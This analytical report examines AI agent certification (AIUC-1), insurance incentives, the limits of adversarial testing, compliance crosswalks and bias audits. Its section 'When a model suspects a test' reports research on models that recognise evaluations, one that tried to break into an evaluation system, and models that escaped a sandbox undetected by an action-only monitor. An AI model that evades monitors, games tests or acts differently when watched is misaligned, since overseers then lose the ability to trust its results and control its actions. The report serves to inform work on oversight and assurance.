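AIUC came out of stealth in July 2025. Its chief executive, Rune Kvist, told Fortune (2025) that regulation from above is "hard to get right" and that AI companies were already backing away from their voluntary commitments. Insurance would be a third way to create good incentives. Kvist compared AIUC-1 to SOC 2 and predicted a $500 billion market for insuring agents. After Schellman signed up as auditor, adoption went through several kinds of organisation:

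- In February 2026, the voice software company ElevenLabs got the first insurance policy based on AIUC-1, according to TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026).
- In May, Fieldguide, which makes software for auditors, had its own agents certified.
- In June, AIUC-1 entered the Cloud Security Alliance's public registry of security assessments. Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Alpharun* (2025), the entry for a sales coaching product, now displays it.
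- On 18 July, Drata added AIUC-1 to its compliance platform, as Drata's *New Framework Support* (2026) announced.
- In August, KPMG became the first of the Big Four accounting firms with a certified agent. It named Fin, Harvey, Cursor and Lovable among the companies that already had certificates.
- By the autumn, Credo AI's governance platform included AIUC-1 as well, according to its competitor Modulos.
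- On 19 October, the AICPA announced a joint certification with AIUC.
- On 18 November, the accounting software company BlackLine announced its certificate. CPA Practice Advisor (2026) carried this news and Fieldguide's.

The AICPA's involvement matters most, because it can bring AIUC-1 to accountants who have never heard of AIUC. The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026) describes the product as combining SOC 2 and AIUC-1 for AI agents. Bramwell's *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (2026) reports that the partners call it the first comprehensive and independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. The product is still in a pilot, with a full launch expected in early 2027.

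The partnership both lowers and raises the risk of capture. Accountants who do this work have to follow the AICPA's ethics code and undergo peer review, so AIUC-1 will gain some of the outside supervision it lacks. But the AICPA has put its name on the product, so it would embarrass itself by finding fault with AIUC's tests. Peer reviewers check accountants' files, and unless the AICPA extends their task, they won't check whether AIUC chose good attacks for its tests.

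### Is it a de facto standard?

AIUC-1 has spread quickly among companies that sell agents and audits, but there is much less evidence that buyers ask for it by name. Mindgard, which sells AI security testing, predicts in *AIUC-1 Explained* that AIUC-1 will be "the answer you'll be expected to know" when a customer or board member asks about agent risk. Zeltser advises vendors that the clearest reason to get certified would be buyers asking for it, but adds that early adoption can help even without that demand. The 250 security chiefs in the consortium could create demand quickly by putting AIUC-1 into their purchasing terms. No public count shows how many have done so.

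Auditors test directly against AIUC-1, which is expected within the scheme because the standard itself sets the criteria. A certificate would become a substitute for the law if auditors or buyers accepted it as evidence that an agent complies with, say, the AI Act. AIUC warns in its submission that AIUC-1 is no substitute for a financial institution's legal obligations, and requirement E012 has the client work out separately which laws apply and how to comply with them. A combined SOC 2 report would create a subtler risk, because an accountant who already has AIUC's test results may feel no need to ask which AI risks the client's own SOC 2 criteria raise.

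An insurer has accepted AIUC-1 as the basis for a policy held by ElevenLabs. This is a weak form of acceptance because AIUC arranged the policy. Acceptance would mean more if an insurer with no link to AIUC gave certified companies a discount or refused to cover uncertified ones. No court or regulator is known to have accepted the certificate as evidence of reasonable care. AIUC sent its standard to the Financial Stability Board as supporting material in a public consultation open to anyone.

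As of December 2026, AIUC-1 is a popular private standard with a good chance of becoming a de facto one, though it still has no gatekeeper as strong as the card networks that enforce PCI DSS.

### One company in every role

Zeltser's main objection is to the chain of incentives. AIUC writes the framework, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. Zack Korman, whom Zeltser cites, argues that this creates a conflict of interest at every step. AIUC may lose clients if it sets a strict requirement, runs a hard test or refuses a certificate. A company that fails also won't buy the insurance.

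Zeltser compares this to credit ratings, where the companies that issue bonds pay the agencies that rate them. The comparison is uncomfortable for AIUC because Kvist has cited Moody's as a model. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that Moody's had downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it rated triple-A in 2006. Banks could take a deal to a rival agency if they disliked the rating. The agencies lost little when the bonds failed, because investors held them.

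AIUC's founders reply that AIUC insures the agents it certifies, so it would lose money directly if a bad agent caused losses. AIUC made the same argument in the podcast with Schellman, saying that the tester has "skin in the game". If this is right, AIUC differs from a rating agency in the most important respect, because it bears losses when it certifies a bad agent.

Insurers have made this work before. Car insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American organisation that crash-tests cars and publishes the results. It normally buys the cars itself instead of letting manufacturers pay for tests. The insurers want accurate results because they pay for the accidents. LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* makes the related argument that letting AI developers pick their own safety auditors creates a conflict of interest, and that mandatory liability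 insurance would make insurers risk their own capital on the assessment.

AIUC's arrangement has elements of both models, because an insurer's money is at stake but the company being tested still pays for the test. Whether the reply succeeds depends on whose money is at stake.

### How much AIUC stands to lose

The little public evidence on this weakens the reply. TBPN Digest reports that traditional insurers back the ElevenLabs policy and that AIUC works through existing insurers. The podcast summary mentions Lloyd's of London. According to Mindgard, AIUC's exposure comes through commission on its insurance partner's business. Mindgard is a vendor with no known access to AIUC's contracts, but its account fits a common arrangement in which an agent designs and sells a policy, an insurance company pays the claims, and the agent keeps part of the premium. Under such an arrangement, a large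 claim hurts the insurance company first, while AIUC loses future commission and perhaps a bonus for low claims.

A simple calculation shows why the share matters. Suppose AIUC earns $60,000 a year in fees and commission from a client whose agent is weak. The weakness adds a 2% chance of a $5 million claim, which is an expected loss of $100,000. AIUC loses money by certifying the agent only if

share of the loss × $100,000 > $60,000

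so it has to carry more than 60% of the loss. If it carries 10%, the weak agent costs AIUC an expected $10,000 and earns it $60,000. These figures are invented, and they leave out AIUC's reputation. They also leave out the insurance partner, which could end the relationship after a few bad claims. That threat is real and may well be enough to keep AIUC careful. But it depends on claims that may take years to arrive, and it comes from the partner, so AIUC's own losses are not what would enforce it.

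Insurance is also optional. Drata says the certificate "can be paired with" AI insurance. If a certified company buys no policy, AIUC loses nothing from a claim against that company. A buyer who finds the "skin in the game" argument persuasive should therefore ask whether the vendor has a policy as well as a certificate. AIUC could strengthen its case by publishing what share of certified agents it insures and what share of each loss it keeps.

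### Which harms count

The ElevenLabs policy covers financial loss from hallucinations (false statements by the agent) and data leaks, according to TBPN Digest. Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification* describes it more broadly as underwriting the actions of the voice agents that ElevenLabs' customers deploy. The full wording, including the limits and exclusions, isn't public. If the narrower description is right, AIUC and its partners have a financial reason to test carefully for hallucinations and leaks, but much less reason to test carefully for bias or catastrophic misuse, even though AIUC-1 has requirements on both.

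Some harms never lead to insurance claims. Suppose a bank's agent wrongly rejects 2,000 loan applicants, and each loses $500 by borrowing elsewhere at a higher rate, for a total of $1 million. Most applicants will never find out why the agent rejected them. If 20 of them sue and win, the bank owes $10,000, which is probably less than its policy's deductible. The insurer pays nothing and has no reason to ask AIUC for a better test. A class action could change this by combining the applicants' claims, but only if someone notices the pattern.

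Some losses, at the other extreme, are too large to insure in full. Neely describes AIUC's premise as the idea that a $20 coding agent can cause $200 million of damage. If the policy pays up to $10 million, the remaining $190 million falls on the company that sold or used the agent and, once that company is bankrupt, on whoever suffered the damage. The insurer pays $10 million whether the damage is $10 million or $200 million, so its incentive to prevent losses stops at the policy's limit.

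Pricing is another difficulty. AIUC staff told the podcast Security & GRC Decoded that historical loss data no longer works for AI. Underwriters need some basis for setting prices, which is a good argument for technical tests. But without useful loss data, nobody yet knows whether agents that do well in AIUC's tests cause fewer losses. AIUC may be surprised by its claims, as cyber insurers were with multi-factor authentication, but its quarterly updates would let it respond quickly.

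### What 900 simulated attacks can prove

AIUC's test counts are large. KPMG's agent faced about 900 tests, and Insurtech Insights reports more than 5,000 adversarial simulations for the AIUC-1 certification behind the ElevenLabs policy. If the tests were a random sample and an agent passed all 900, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate would be about 0.33%. If it passed all 5,000, the limit would be about 0.06%.

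Adversarial tests aren't a random sample, though, because AIUC chooses attacks it knows or can invent. A new type of attack could succeed every time against an agent that withstood all 900.

The tests also resemble one another. Suppose AIUC took 30 basic attacks and wrote 30 versions of each, changing the language or the cover story. If an agent that resists one version nearly always resists the other 29, the 900 tests provide about as much information as 30. The upper limit would then be 9.5%, even if the 30 basic attacks were a random sample. AIUC hasn't said how varied its attacks are, so a buyer can't tell whether the correct limit is closer to 0.33% or 9.5%.

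Even at the better figure, a determined attacker could well succeed. If each attempt has a 0.33% chance of success and the attempts are independent, someone who makes 300 of them has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Software can make 300 attempts in minutes unless the company limits them.

The tests can also overstate how often an agent fails. Ordinary customers don't try to trick a refund agent, so it may fail far less often in daily use than in AIUC's tests. The tests are better at finding faults than at measuring how many remain, because each failed test shows the company a specific weakness to fix, however the tests were chosen.

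AIUC retests every quarter, and it told the Financial Stability Board that a new model, tool or set of instructions should trigger a targeted reassessment. But AIUC-1 only requires the company being tested to approve such changes formally and test them internally, so up to three months may pass before anyone outside the company tests them.

### Does this amount to capture?

Researchers sometimes use the word "capture" too freely. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss proposed a demanding standard of proof. Anyone alleging capture should give a defensible account of what the public interest requires, show that the industry deliberately tried to move the rules, and show that the rules did move away from the public interest and towards the industry's.

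Article 14 gives a reasonable account of the public interest in human oversight, at least for high-risk systems in Europe. AIUC-1's nearest equivalent is optional and weaker than what AIUC recommended to regulators, so it falls short of that interest. But nothing public shows that sellers of agents pressed AIUC to weaken the requirement, that an earlier version was stricter, or that AIUC passed an agent it should have failed. The charge of capture is therefore unproven by Carpenter and Moss's standard.

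AIUC's structure would still make capture easy. The people who profit from certificates control the standard's content and enforcement, while loan applicants and others whom an agent may harm have no part in either. In its submission, AIUC acknowledges some of this danger by disclosing a commercial interest in assurance and warning that too few assurance providers or testing methods can become "a source of correlated false confidence". If every buyer comes to demand AIUC-1, that warning will apply to AIUC first, because one bad test would affect hundreds of certified agents at once.

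## Measuring dilution: what passing the tests shows

AIUC-1 is stricter than its official source on adversarial testing but less strict than the AI Act on human oversight, so a single rating of a standard's strictness can hide where it is weak. Measuring dilution requires tracing each requirement individually, from the source text to the test.

Suppose a law sets 20 requirements for credit-scoring systems, and a vendor's crosswalk leaves out two of them. Six of its 18 controls require less than the law does. The other 12 are as strict as the law, but the tests for four of them only check that a document exists, and at one lender those documents describe practices the staff don't follow. That lender can be sure of meeting only eight of the 20 requirements, or 40%, although its dashboard shows 18 passes out of 18.

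### How to measure each loss

Missing requirements are the easiest to count. Two people who haven't seen the crosswalk write down everything the source text asks for, then look for each item in the crosswalk. They can't start from the vendor's list, because a requirement the vendor overlooked won't be on it. They should also mark the omissions that could hurt somebody.

To find narrow controls, a reviewer tries to describe a company that passes the control and still breaks the law, such as the lender with a deactivation policy but no stop button. The measure is the share of mapped requirements for which reviewers can describe such a company. A clever reviewer can find a far-fetched loophole in almost any control, so reviewers should also estimate how common such companies are likely to be.

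To learn what passing a document-based test shows, someone has to take a random sample of passes and check in the field what actually happens. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan's *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013) reports an experiment with 473 factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Independent engineers repeated some of the auditors' measurements. Under the usual rules, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, while the engineers found that 59% did. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and checked their work. Those auditors reported far more accurately, and the factories polluted less.

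The equivalent for human oversight would be to visit 100 lenders whose compliance platform shows a green tick for it and ask the staff on duty to stop the credit model. If staff at 30 of the lenders couldn't, the false-pass rate would be 30%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 22% to 40%. Nobody appears to have published such a study of a compliance platform's AI tests.

### Does security certification predict fewer incidents?

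Another approach is to ignore the wording and count what goes wrong at companies that pass. Researchers have tried this with security certificates, which have existed long enough to study.

The most impressive figure comes from Cyber Essentials, a British government scheme launched in 2014 that covers five basic controls: firewalls, secure settings, software updates, access control and malware protection. The government says organisations with these controls make 92% fewer insurance claims. But it publicises the figure without the sizes of the two groups or any adjustment for other differences between them, and careful companies are more likely to apply. Suppose careful companies have a 1% chance of a claim each year and careless ones 9%, only careful companies get certified, and the rest of the market is half careful and half careless. Certified companies would then make 80% fewer claims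 (1% against 5%) even if certification changed nothing.

Such and colleagues at Lancaster University avoided this problem by testing the controls instead of comparing companies. In *Basic Cyber Hygiene: Does It Work?* (2019), they took 200 vulnerabilities that attackers could exploit over the internet with widely available tools, and assessed how well the scheme's five controls would mitigate them on small firms' networks. The controls fully or partly mitigated more than 99%. This is strong evidence that the controls work against common attacks if companies actually operate them, but it doesn't show how many certified companies do.

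Cyber Essentials could help answer that question too. Companies complete a self-assessment questionnaire for the basic version, while for Cyber Essentials Plus an assessor also checks the same five controls with technical tests. Comparing claims under the two versions would give some idea of what the tests add, although companies that choose the stricter version are probably more careful to begin with.

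The evidence on PCI DSS, the payment card standard, is favourable but weak. In a 2011 Ponemon Institute survey of 670 security and IT staff, 64% of those at compliant organisations reported no breach of card data in the previous two years, against 38% of those at non-compliant ones. But the respondents judged their own compliance, and the survey's sponsor sold security products. Verizon reported in 2015 that none of the breached companies it had investigated over ten years was fully compliant at the time of the breach. But an investigator who already knows how the thieves got in will nearly always find a failed control. Target had passed its PCI assessment in September 2013, about two months before thieves began stealing some 40 million card numbers from its shops.

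Research on ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard, has mostly measured financial results instead of security incidents. Hsu, Wang and Lu (2016) found no clear financial benefit from certification, while Podrecca and colleagues (2022) found higher profitability among 143 listed American companies after they were certified. Profits are a poor guide to security, since a certificate can win contracts without preventing attacks. Incident counts can also mislead, because the standard requires companies to record incidents, and the count may rise because staff have started writing them down.

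Kwon and Johnson (2018) used a better research design to study American hospitals that attested to meeting federal standards for electronic health records, which included protecting patient data. They matched these hospitals with similar ones that had not attested and compared how breaches changed in each group. Attesting hospitals had fewer breaches by outsiders at first, but no further improvement the following year. Accidental breaches by staff rose and later fell, and malicious breaches by staff were not linked to attestation. Matching can't remove every difference between hospitals, but these results are more believable than a raw comparison of claims.

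Angst and colleagues (2017) studied data on more than 5,000 American hospitals and found that more security technology did not by itself reduce breaches. The technology helped more in hospitals that had built it into their daily work than in those that had adopted it mainly for show.

A certificate can attract untrustworthy companies. Benjamin Edelman, an economist, checked websites that carried the TRUSTe privacy seal against safety ratings from SiteAdvisor, which tested sites for spam and harmful downloads. About 5.4% of sites with the seal were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of all the sites tested. TRUSTe's requirements were lenient, and a dubious site had more to gain from the seal than a site that customers already trusted. An AI certificate that is easy to get could attract untrustworthy sellers for the same reasons.

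The security evidence is therefore much stronger for specific controls against known attacks than for certificates. This is a problem for AI because companies know less about which controls prevent harm there.

### New York's bias audits

The closest test in AI is Local Law 144, a law on hiring software that New York City has enforced since July 2023. Employers that use certain automated tools to hire or promote people must get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026).

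The law's metric is the *impact ratio*, the rate at which a tool selects one group divided by the rate for the group with the highest selection rate. If a tool selects 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. The New York law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish 0.75 and keep using the tool, though other discrimination laws still apply.

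When a tool scores candidates instead of selecting them, the city compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) argue in *Local Law 144* that this can't reliably detect bias because it ignores how scores differ across the rest of the range. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is a perfect 1.0. But if men have the 20 highest scores and the employer interviews only the top 20, no woman gets an interview.

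The audits also cover only sex and race or ethnicity. For this reason, *Null Compliance* (2024) calls them "disparate impact" studies instead of bias audits. Discrimination law in the city also protects older and disabled applicants, and a tool that rejected everyone over 55 could still have good ratios. The official text already has these gaps before any vendor interprets it.

Auditors may do more than the law requires. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) adds two sets of criteria to the impact ratios, one on how the organisation controls the risk of bias and one on how it decides which harms to deal with first. Vendors have automated the legal minimum, and in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe building such a tool at the auditing company Eticas. The formula is a simple division,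 but they ran into problems with how reliable the data was and which groups it included.

*Null Compliance* reports that 155 students checked 391 employers for compliance and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, so fewer than 5% of the employers had posted an audit. The other 373 may not have broken the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) points out that employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. Nearly all the posted audits had ratios above 0.8. Outsiders can't tell whether this is because the tools were fair or because employers with bad results concluded that the law didn't apply to them.

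In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144 "ineffective". The city's consumer agency had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that these concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and public posting. When the comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's complaint line, 75% never reached the agency, and one caller was told to complain to the employer.

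The agency replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and cited limited resources. It agreed to adopt 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. But it declined to find out why it received so few complaints, to look for violations before receiving a complaint, or to fully investigate the comptroller's 17 findings.

Since the city government chose this metric, the case can't show that vendors choose worse ones. Groves and colleagues (2024) report that industry lobbying narrowed the definition of the tools covered, so companies did influence the law, but not through a compliance product. The case does show that a public body's precise formula can miss much of the harm it is meant to measure, and that employers can avoid it by deciding that it doesn't apply to them. Clients of a compliance platform can do the same by marking a requirement as out of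 scope. A vendor's metric may be better, because the vendor can correct it within weeks, but outsiders can rarely study it. The students could look for audits because the law made employers publish them, and the comptroller had the authority to demand the agency's files, but nobody has equivalent powers over a private dashboard.

### What auditors say they lack

Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners who worked with the New York law. Auditors had great difficulty getting data from employers and from the companies that make the tools. The law requires an "impartial evaluation by an independent auditor" (quoted in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, 2024), but the interviewees disagreed widely about who qualified as an independent auditor.

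Larger interview studies describe similar problems outside New York. Schiff and colleagues (2024) interviewed 34 people involved in AI ethics audits in seven countries. The audits concentrated on bias, privacy and explainability, and auditors struggled with ambiguous regulations and too little data. Few had a way to measure whether an audit had succeeded. Ojewale and colleagues (2025) interviewed 35 audit practitioners and catalogued more than 400 tools. They found many tools for evaluating models but far fewer for other parts of the job, such as holding companies accountable for audit findings.

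These studies rely on volunteers, and auditors may exaggerate a shortage of standards because they hope to supply them. But *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025), a review of the research, also reports a lack of standard audit tools and metrics, and poor documentation by developers.

When an auditor has no accepted measure of effective human oversight, a yes-or-no test from a vendor's platform is convenient even if it measures something else. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) say that most existing approaches to evaluating AI have no evidence that they are effective. They tried their own approach on two real systems, one that tags business documents and one that helps allocate housing, and asked six experts to assess it. The early results were good, but they did not try to establish that better processes cause better outcomes.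 They describe this as a widely accepted premise, and most AI governance controls depend on it.

### Which safety concerns survive

Besides bias, which at least has a metric, researchers who study the most advanced AI worry about dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, about models that deceive the people overseeing them, and about people losing control of a system. The table shows how far two popular control lists, ISO/IEC 42001 and the Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix, cover these three concerns.

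A concern is "present" if a control names it and requires the company to look for it in the model, and "partial" if a control covers some of it. It is "absent" if a company could pass every specific control without considering it. General duties to assess risk don't count, because the company chooses which risks to include in the assessment.

| Concern | ISO/IEC 42001 | AI Controls Matrix | What is missing |
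|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | Partial: assessing effects on society, verifying the system | Partial: impact assessment, threat analysis | A test of what the model can help people do, and a level at which the company must act |
| Deception by the model | Absent | Absent: the controls on attacks concern outsiders fooling the model | Any check on whether the model misleads its users or overseers |
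| Loss of human control | Partial: monitoring, with human oversight in the guidance | Partial: human supervision, limits on what agents may access | A test of whether the system obeys a stop command and stays within its limits |

None of the six entries is marked "present". Another reader might change one or two, for instance by counting a thorough societal impact assessment as full coverage of dangerous capabilities. A better mark for deception would be harder to defend.

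Both lists are meant for all kinds of organisations, so these gaps don't make them badly made. A lender gains nothing from testing whether its credit model understands viruses. The gaps matter when the developer of a very capable model relies on the same list. Anthropic, for example, got an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in January 2025. It does test its models for dangerous capabilities, but under its own safety policy, so a customer can't learn anything about those tests from the certificate alone.

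Official texts do contain these concerns. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has developers of the most capable models assess risks from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. If a platform maps the code to a hub framework with no control on deception, the mapper has to add one, or the mapping will leave out the most serious risks.

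### When a model suspects a test

The obvious remedy is to test behaviour instead of documents. This works well for a credit-scoring model, which can't tell a test case from a real applicant, but more capable systems sometimes can, and they may behave differently when tested. Volkswagen's engineers programmed diesel cars to recognise a laboratory emissions test and run cleanly until it was over, whereas an AI system can do something similar without anyone deliberately programming it to.

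The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models before release, warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that let people monitor AI are weakening. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be under evaluation. The model may have behaved exactly as it would have otherwise, but a clean result can't prove that on its own.

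Suppose a model passes 59 runs out of 59. If the runs are a random sample, its failure rate is probably below 5%. But if the model suspects a test in 96% of them, only about two of the 59 show how it behaves when it doesn't, and two clean runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to 78%. Even 1,000 clean runs would include only about 40 without suspicion, which gives an upper limit of about 7%. If suspicion doesn't change the model's behaviour, the original 5% limit holds. The tester therefore needs to know how much suspicion changes the model's behaviour.

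It is unclear how awareness of being tested changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) complains that Anthropic reported how often the model is aware of tests but hardly anything about how this changes what it does. By Anthropic's scoring, awareness shaped a real choice in 43% of the transcripts from its automated behaviour audit, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. Those choices may have been better or worse than the ones the model would otherwise have made.

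Apollo Research (2026), a safety laboratory, says that the problem increasingly affects tests for deception, because a model may behave more safely when it recognises that it is being tested. In AISI's tests, two earlier Anthropic models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, never spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research. AISI would not conclude that they never would, partly because they might have recognised the evaluation.

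A model can also cheat. AISI found that the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the evaluation system during a cybersecurity test that a configuration error had made impossible to solve. If it had succeeded, a pass-or-fail score might have recorded a pass.

Companies can also monitor a model while it works, usually with a second model that reads its actions and written reasoning. AISI's findings make this monitoring less reassuring too. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, describes a simulated test in which researchers told models to break out of a restricted environment while a monitor checked only their actions. In the weakest environment, Mythos 5.2 escaped undetected in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of its runs overall. If it refused as often in the weakest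 environment, about 16% of all runs there ended in an undetected escape. The researchers had switched off the model's safeguards for the test, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions.

Written reasoning is also becoming less informative. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any steps for a monitor to read. The previous best was about six minutes. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) say in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind these findings, that some of the properties are weakening faster than they expected.

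AISI still considers monitoring useful, and behavioural tests are still much better evidence than a policy document. A failed test is convincing whether or not the model identified it as a possible test, but a pass needs more support. That support could include tests built from records of real work, a comparison of how the model behaves with and without signs of a test, and checks on its behaviour after release. European regulators responded similarly to the Volkswagen scandal by adding emissions tests on ordinary roads.

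### A modest test for many or a demanding one for few

Vendors can reasonably reply to most of these criticisms that a modest test passed by thousands of companies may prevent more harm than a demanding one that few attempt. Suppose 10,000 companies have a total of 1,000 serious AI incidents a year. If 5,000 of them adopt a modest test that prevents 10% of their incidents, it prevents 50 a year. If 300 adopt a demanding test that prevents 60%, it prevents 18.

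The reply depends on several facts that nobody has measured, including how many companies change anything and where the harm happens. If four-fifths of the 5,000 companies already did what the modest test requires, it prevents ten incidents instead of 50, and the demanding test prevents more. If the 300 companies cause half of all incidents, the demanding test prevents 300 incidents a year, while the modest one prevents about 74, even if all 300 companies use it.

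The modest test can also replace the demanding one. Suppose those 300 companies already use the demanding test when the modest one appears. The modest test prevents about 24 incidents at the other 4,700 companies that adopt it. But if 100 of the 300 switch to the cheaper test because buyers accept either, about 83 more incidents happen. Vendors could show whether this occurs by publishing how many clients drop stricter tests after getting a badge.

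A randomised trial would show most clearly whether a test works. California's workplace safety agency chose some workplaces for inspection at random, so Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) could compare 409 of them with 409 similar workplaces that it had not inspected. Injuries fell by 9.4% more at the inspected workplaces, and the researchers found no job losses. This supports the vendors' argument, because an ordinary inspection is a fairly modest test.

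A compliance platform could run such a trial by adding a stop drill for a random half of its clients that use AI. A year later, an outsider would visit both halves unannounced and ask the staff to stop the AI system. If the drill cut the share of companies that couldn't stop it from 30% to 15%, about 120 companies in each half would usually be enough to detect the difference. Showing that the drill prevents harm would take about 13,500 companies in each half, if one company in ten has an incident each year and the drill prevents a tenth of those incidents. Few platforms have that many clients, so insurers or regulators would have to pool the data.

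## Checking a crosswalk before relying on it

A bank that wants to buy a credit-scoring model can't run a randomised trial first, but two of its staff can check the seller's crosswalk in two or three days. Suppose the crosswalk has 120 rows, each linking a requirement of the EU AI Act to a control on the seller's compliance platform. The two readers should:

1. confirm the edition and date of both documents;
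2. find out who made the crosswalk, and how;
3. read the requirements that have no match;
4. compare a random sample of rows with the source text;
5. trace the controls in the sample to their tests;
6. read the scope and exceptions in the audit report.

### Dates, authors and gaps

A crosswalk should be newer than the latest change to either document it maps. For the AI Act, that currently means after the amendment of July 2026. Most rows of an older mapping may still be right, but readers have to check every amended article themselves. On NIST's public list, a January 2023 crosswalk to ISO/IEC 23894, a standard on AI risk management, is labeled "superseded", and a revision from August 2025 appears beside it. The entry for Microsoft's crosswalk to ISO/IEC 42001 has no date, so users can't tell from the list whether it is current.

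Knowing who wrote a crosswalk helps readers find out what the author sells, but the method matters more. Scarfone and colleagues complain that people often map documents as "an abstract exercise", without recording the purpose, scope or intended users. Without that record, a bank may mistake a list of related passages for evidence of compliance. If the seller has published no method, the bank can pick a row and ask whoever did the mapping, who should be able to say what a company that passes the control would still have to do to meet the requirement.

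The readers need to sort the unmatched requirements by who must meet them, because the seller isn't responsible for them all. Suppose they find nine. Six are duties of public authorities and assessment bodies, which no seller could perform. Two fall on the bank as deployer, which needs its own controls for assigning human oversight to competent people and keeping the system's logs for at least six months. The last is the provider's duty to report serious incidents, which the mapper missed.

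### Two readers, 20 rows

The readers should pick the sample with a random number generator instead of letting the seller choose. They should also read every row where a failure could seriously hurt somebody, such as the one on the stop button, because a random sample of 20 from 120 has a five-in-six chance of missing any particular row. They should leave those extra rows out of the percentages.

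For each sampled row, both readers separately ask whether a company could pass the control and still break the requirement. They write down a verdict and a reason before comparing notes. Suppose the results are:

| | Second reader: adequate | Second reader: inadequate |
|---|---|---|
| First reader: adequate | 11 | 2 |
| First reader: inadequate | 2 | 5 |

They agree on 16 of the 20 rows, or 80%, but some of that agreement could be luck. Each reader called 13 rows adequate (65%) and 7 inadequate (35%). Two people who handed out verdicts at random in those proportions would agree on 0.65 × 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.35 = 54.5% of rows. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. It is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect:

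(0.80 − 0.545) / (1 − 0.545) = 0.56

With only 20 rows, the 95% interval for kappa runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.9, so the bank can't conclude much about how good its readers are. The bank can learn more from the four disputed rows. One reader may have taken "users" to mean the bank's staff while the other took it to mean loan applicants, in which case the control is ambiguous and the seller should reword it.

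After discussion, the readers accept three of the disputed rows and reject one. That makes 6 inadequate rows out of 20, or 30%, with a 95% interval of roughly 12% to 54%. In the whole crosswalk, somewhere between 14 and 65 rows are probably inadequate. (The interval is slightly too wide, because the usual formula ignores the fact that the readers have already seen a sixth of the table.)

### What the sample can decide

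The bank should set its limit before anyone reads a row. Suppose it will rely on the crosswalk if at most 10% of the rows, or 12, are inadequate. If exactly 12 were inadequate, the chance of finding six or more of them in a sample of 20 would be about one in 200. The bank should therefore not treat the crosswalk as evidence of compliance, but it can still use it as an index to the seller's documents.

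This verdict depends on how the readers judged the four disputed rows. If they had accepted all four, they would have found five inadequate rows, and the interval would start at about 9%, just below the bank's limit. In that case, the bank should read more rows before rejecting the crosswalk.

A larger sample is also worth the time when the bank wants an estimate for planning. The readers need to check about 49 rows to estimate the share of inadequate rows to within about 10 percentage points. At 15 minutes a row, that takes each of them about 12 hours, compared with 5 hours for the sample of 20 and 30 hours for the whole table. If the bank intends to depend on individual rows, it has to read all of them, because a sample of 20 doesn't show which of the 100 unread rows are inadequate.

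A sample of 20 rows was too small to justify accepting this crosswalk. Even if all 20 had been adequate, up to 15 of the 120 rows could still have been inadequate at the 95% confidence level, which is more than the bank allows. The bank would need to check 24 rows and find no failures.

### From the control to the audit report

The readers next look up the tests for the 14 controls they found adequate. If five of those tests only check that a policy exists, nine of the original 20 rows, or 45%, have both an adequate control and a test of what people actually do.

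Interviews can help check a crosswalk. Kim and colleagues designed their assurance process around interviews with everyone from managers and developers to end-users and people the system affects, to examine how an organisation builds and runs a system as well as what it produces. A bank can do a small version in an hour. It can ask the seller's engineer how to halt the credit model, then ask one of its own loan officers who has tried the system. If the loan officer doesn't know, the seller's training records are weak evidence that the training worked.

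The audit report comes last because the readers now know what to look for. The accounting firm Plante Moran lists the marks of a good SOC report, and several of them are important for AI:

- The system boundary should include the credit model, and not just the website around it.
- The testing period for a Type 2 report is commonly six to 12 months. A shorter period may contain only one or two retrainings of the model.
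- The report should state whether it uses the *carve-out* method, which leaves a supplier's controls outside the audit. If the seller's product runs on another company's model and the auditor carved that company out, this audit didn't test the model supplier's controls.
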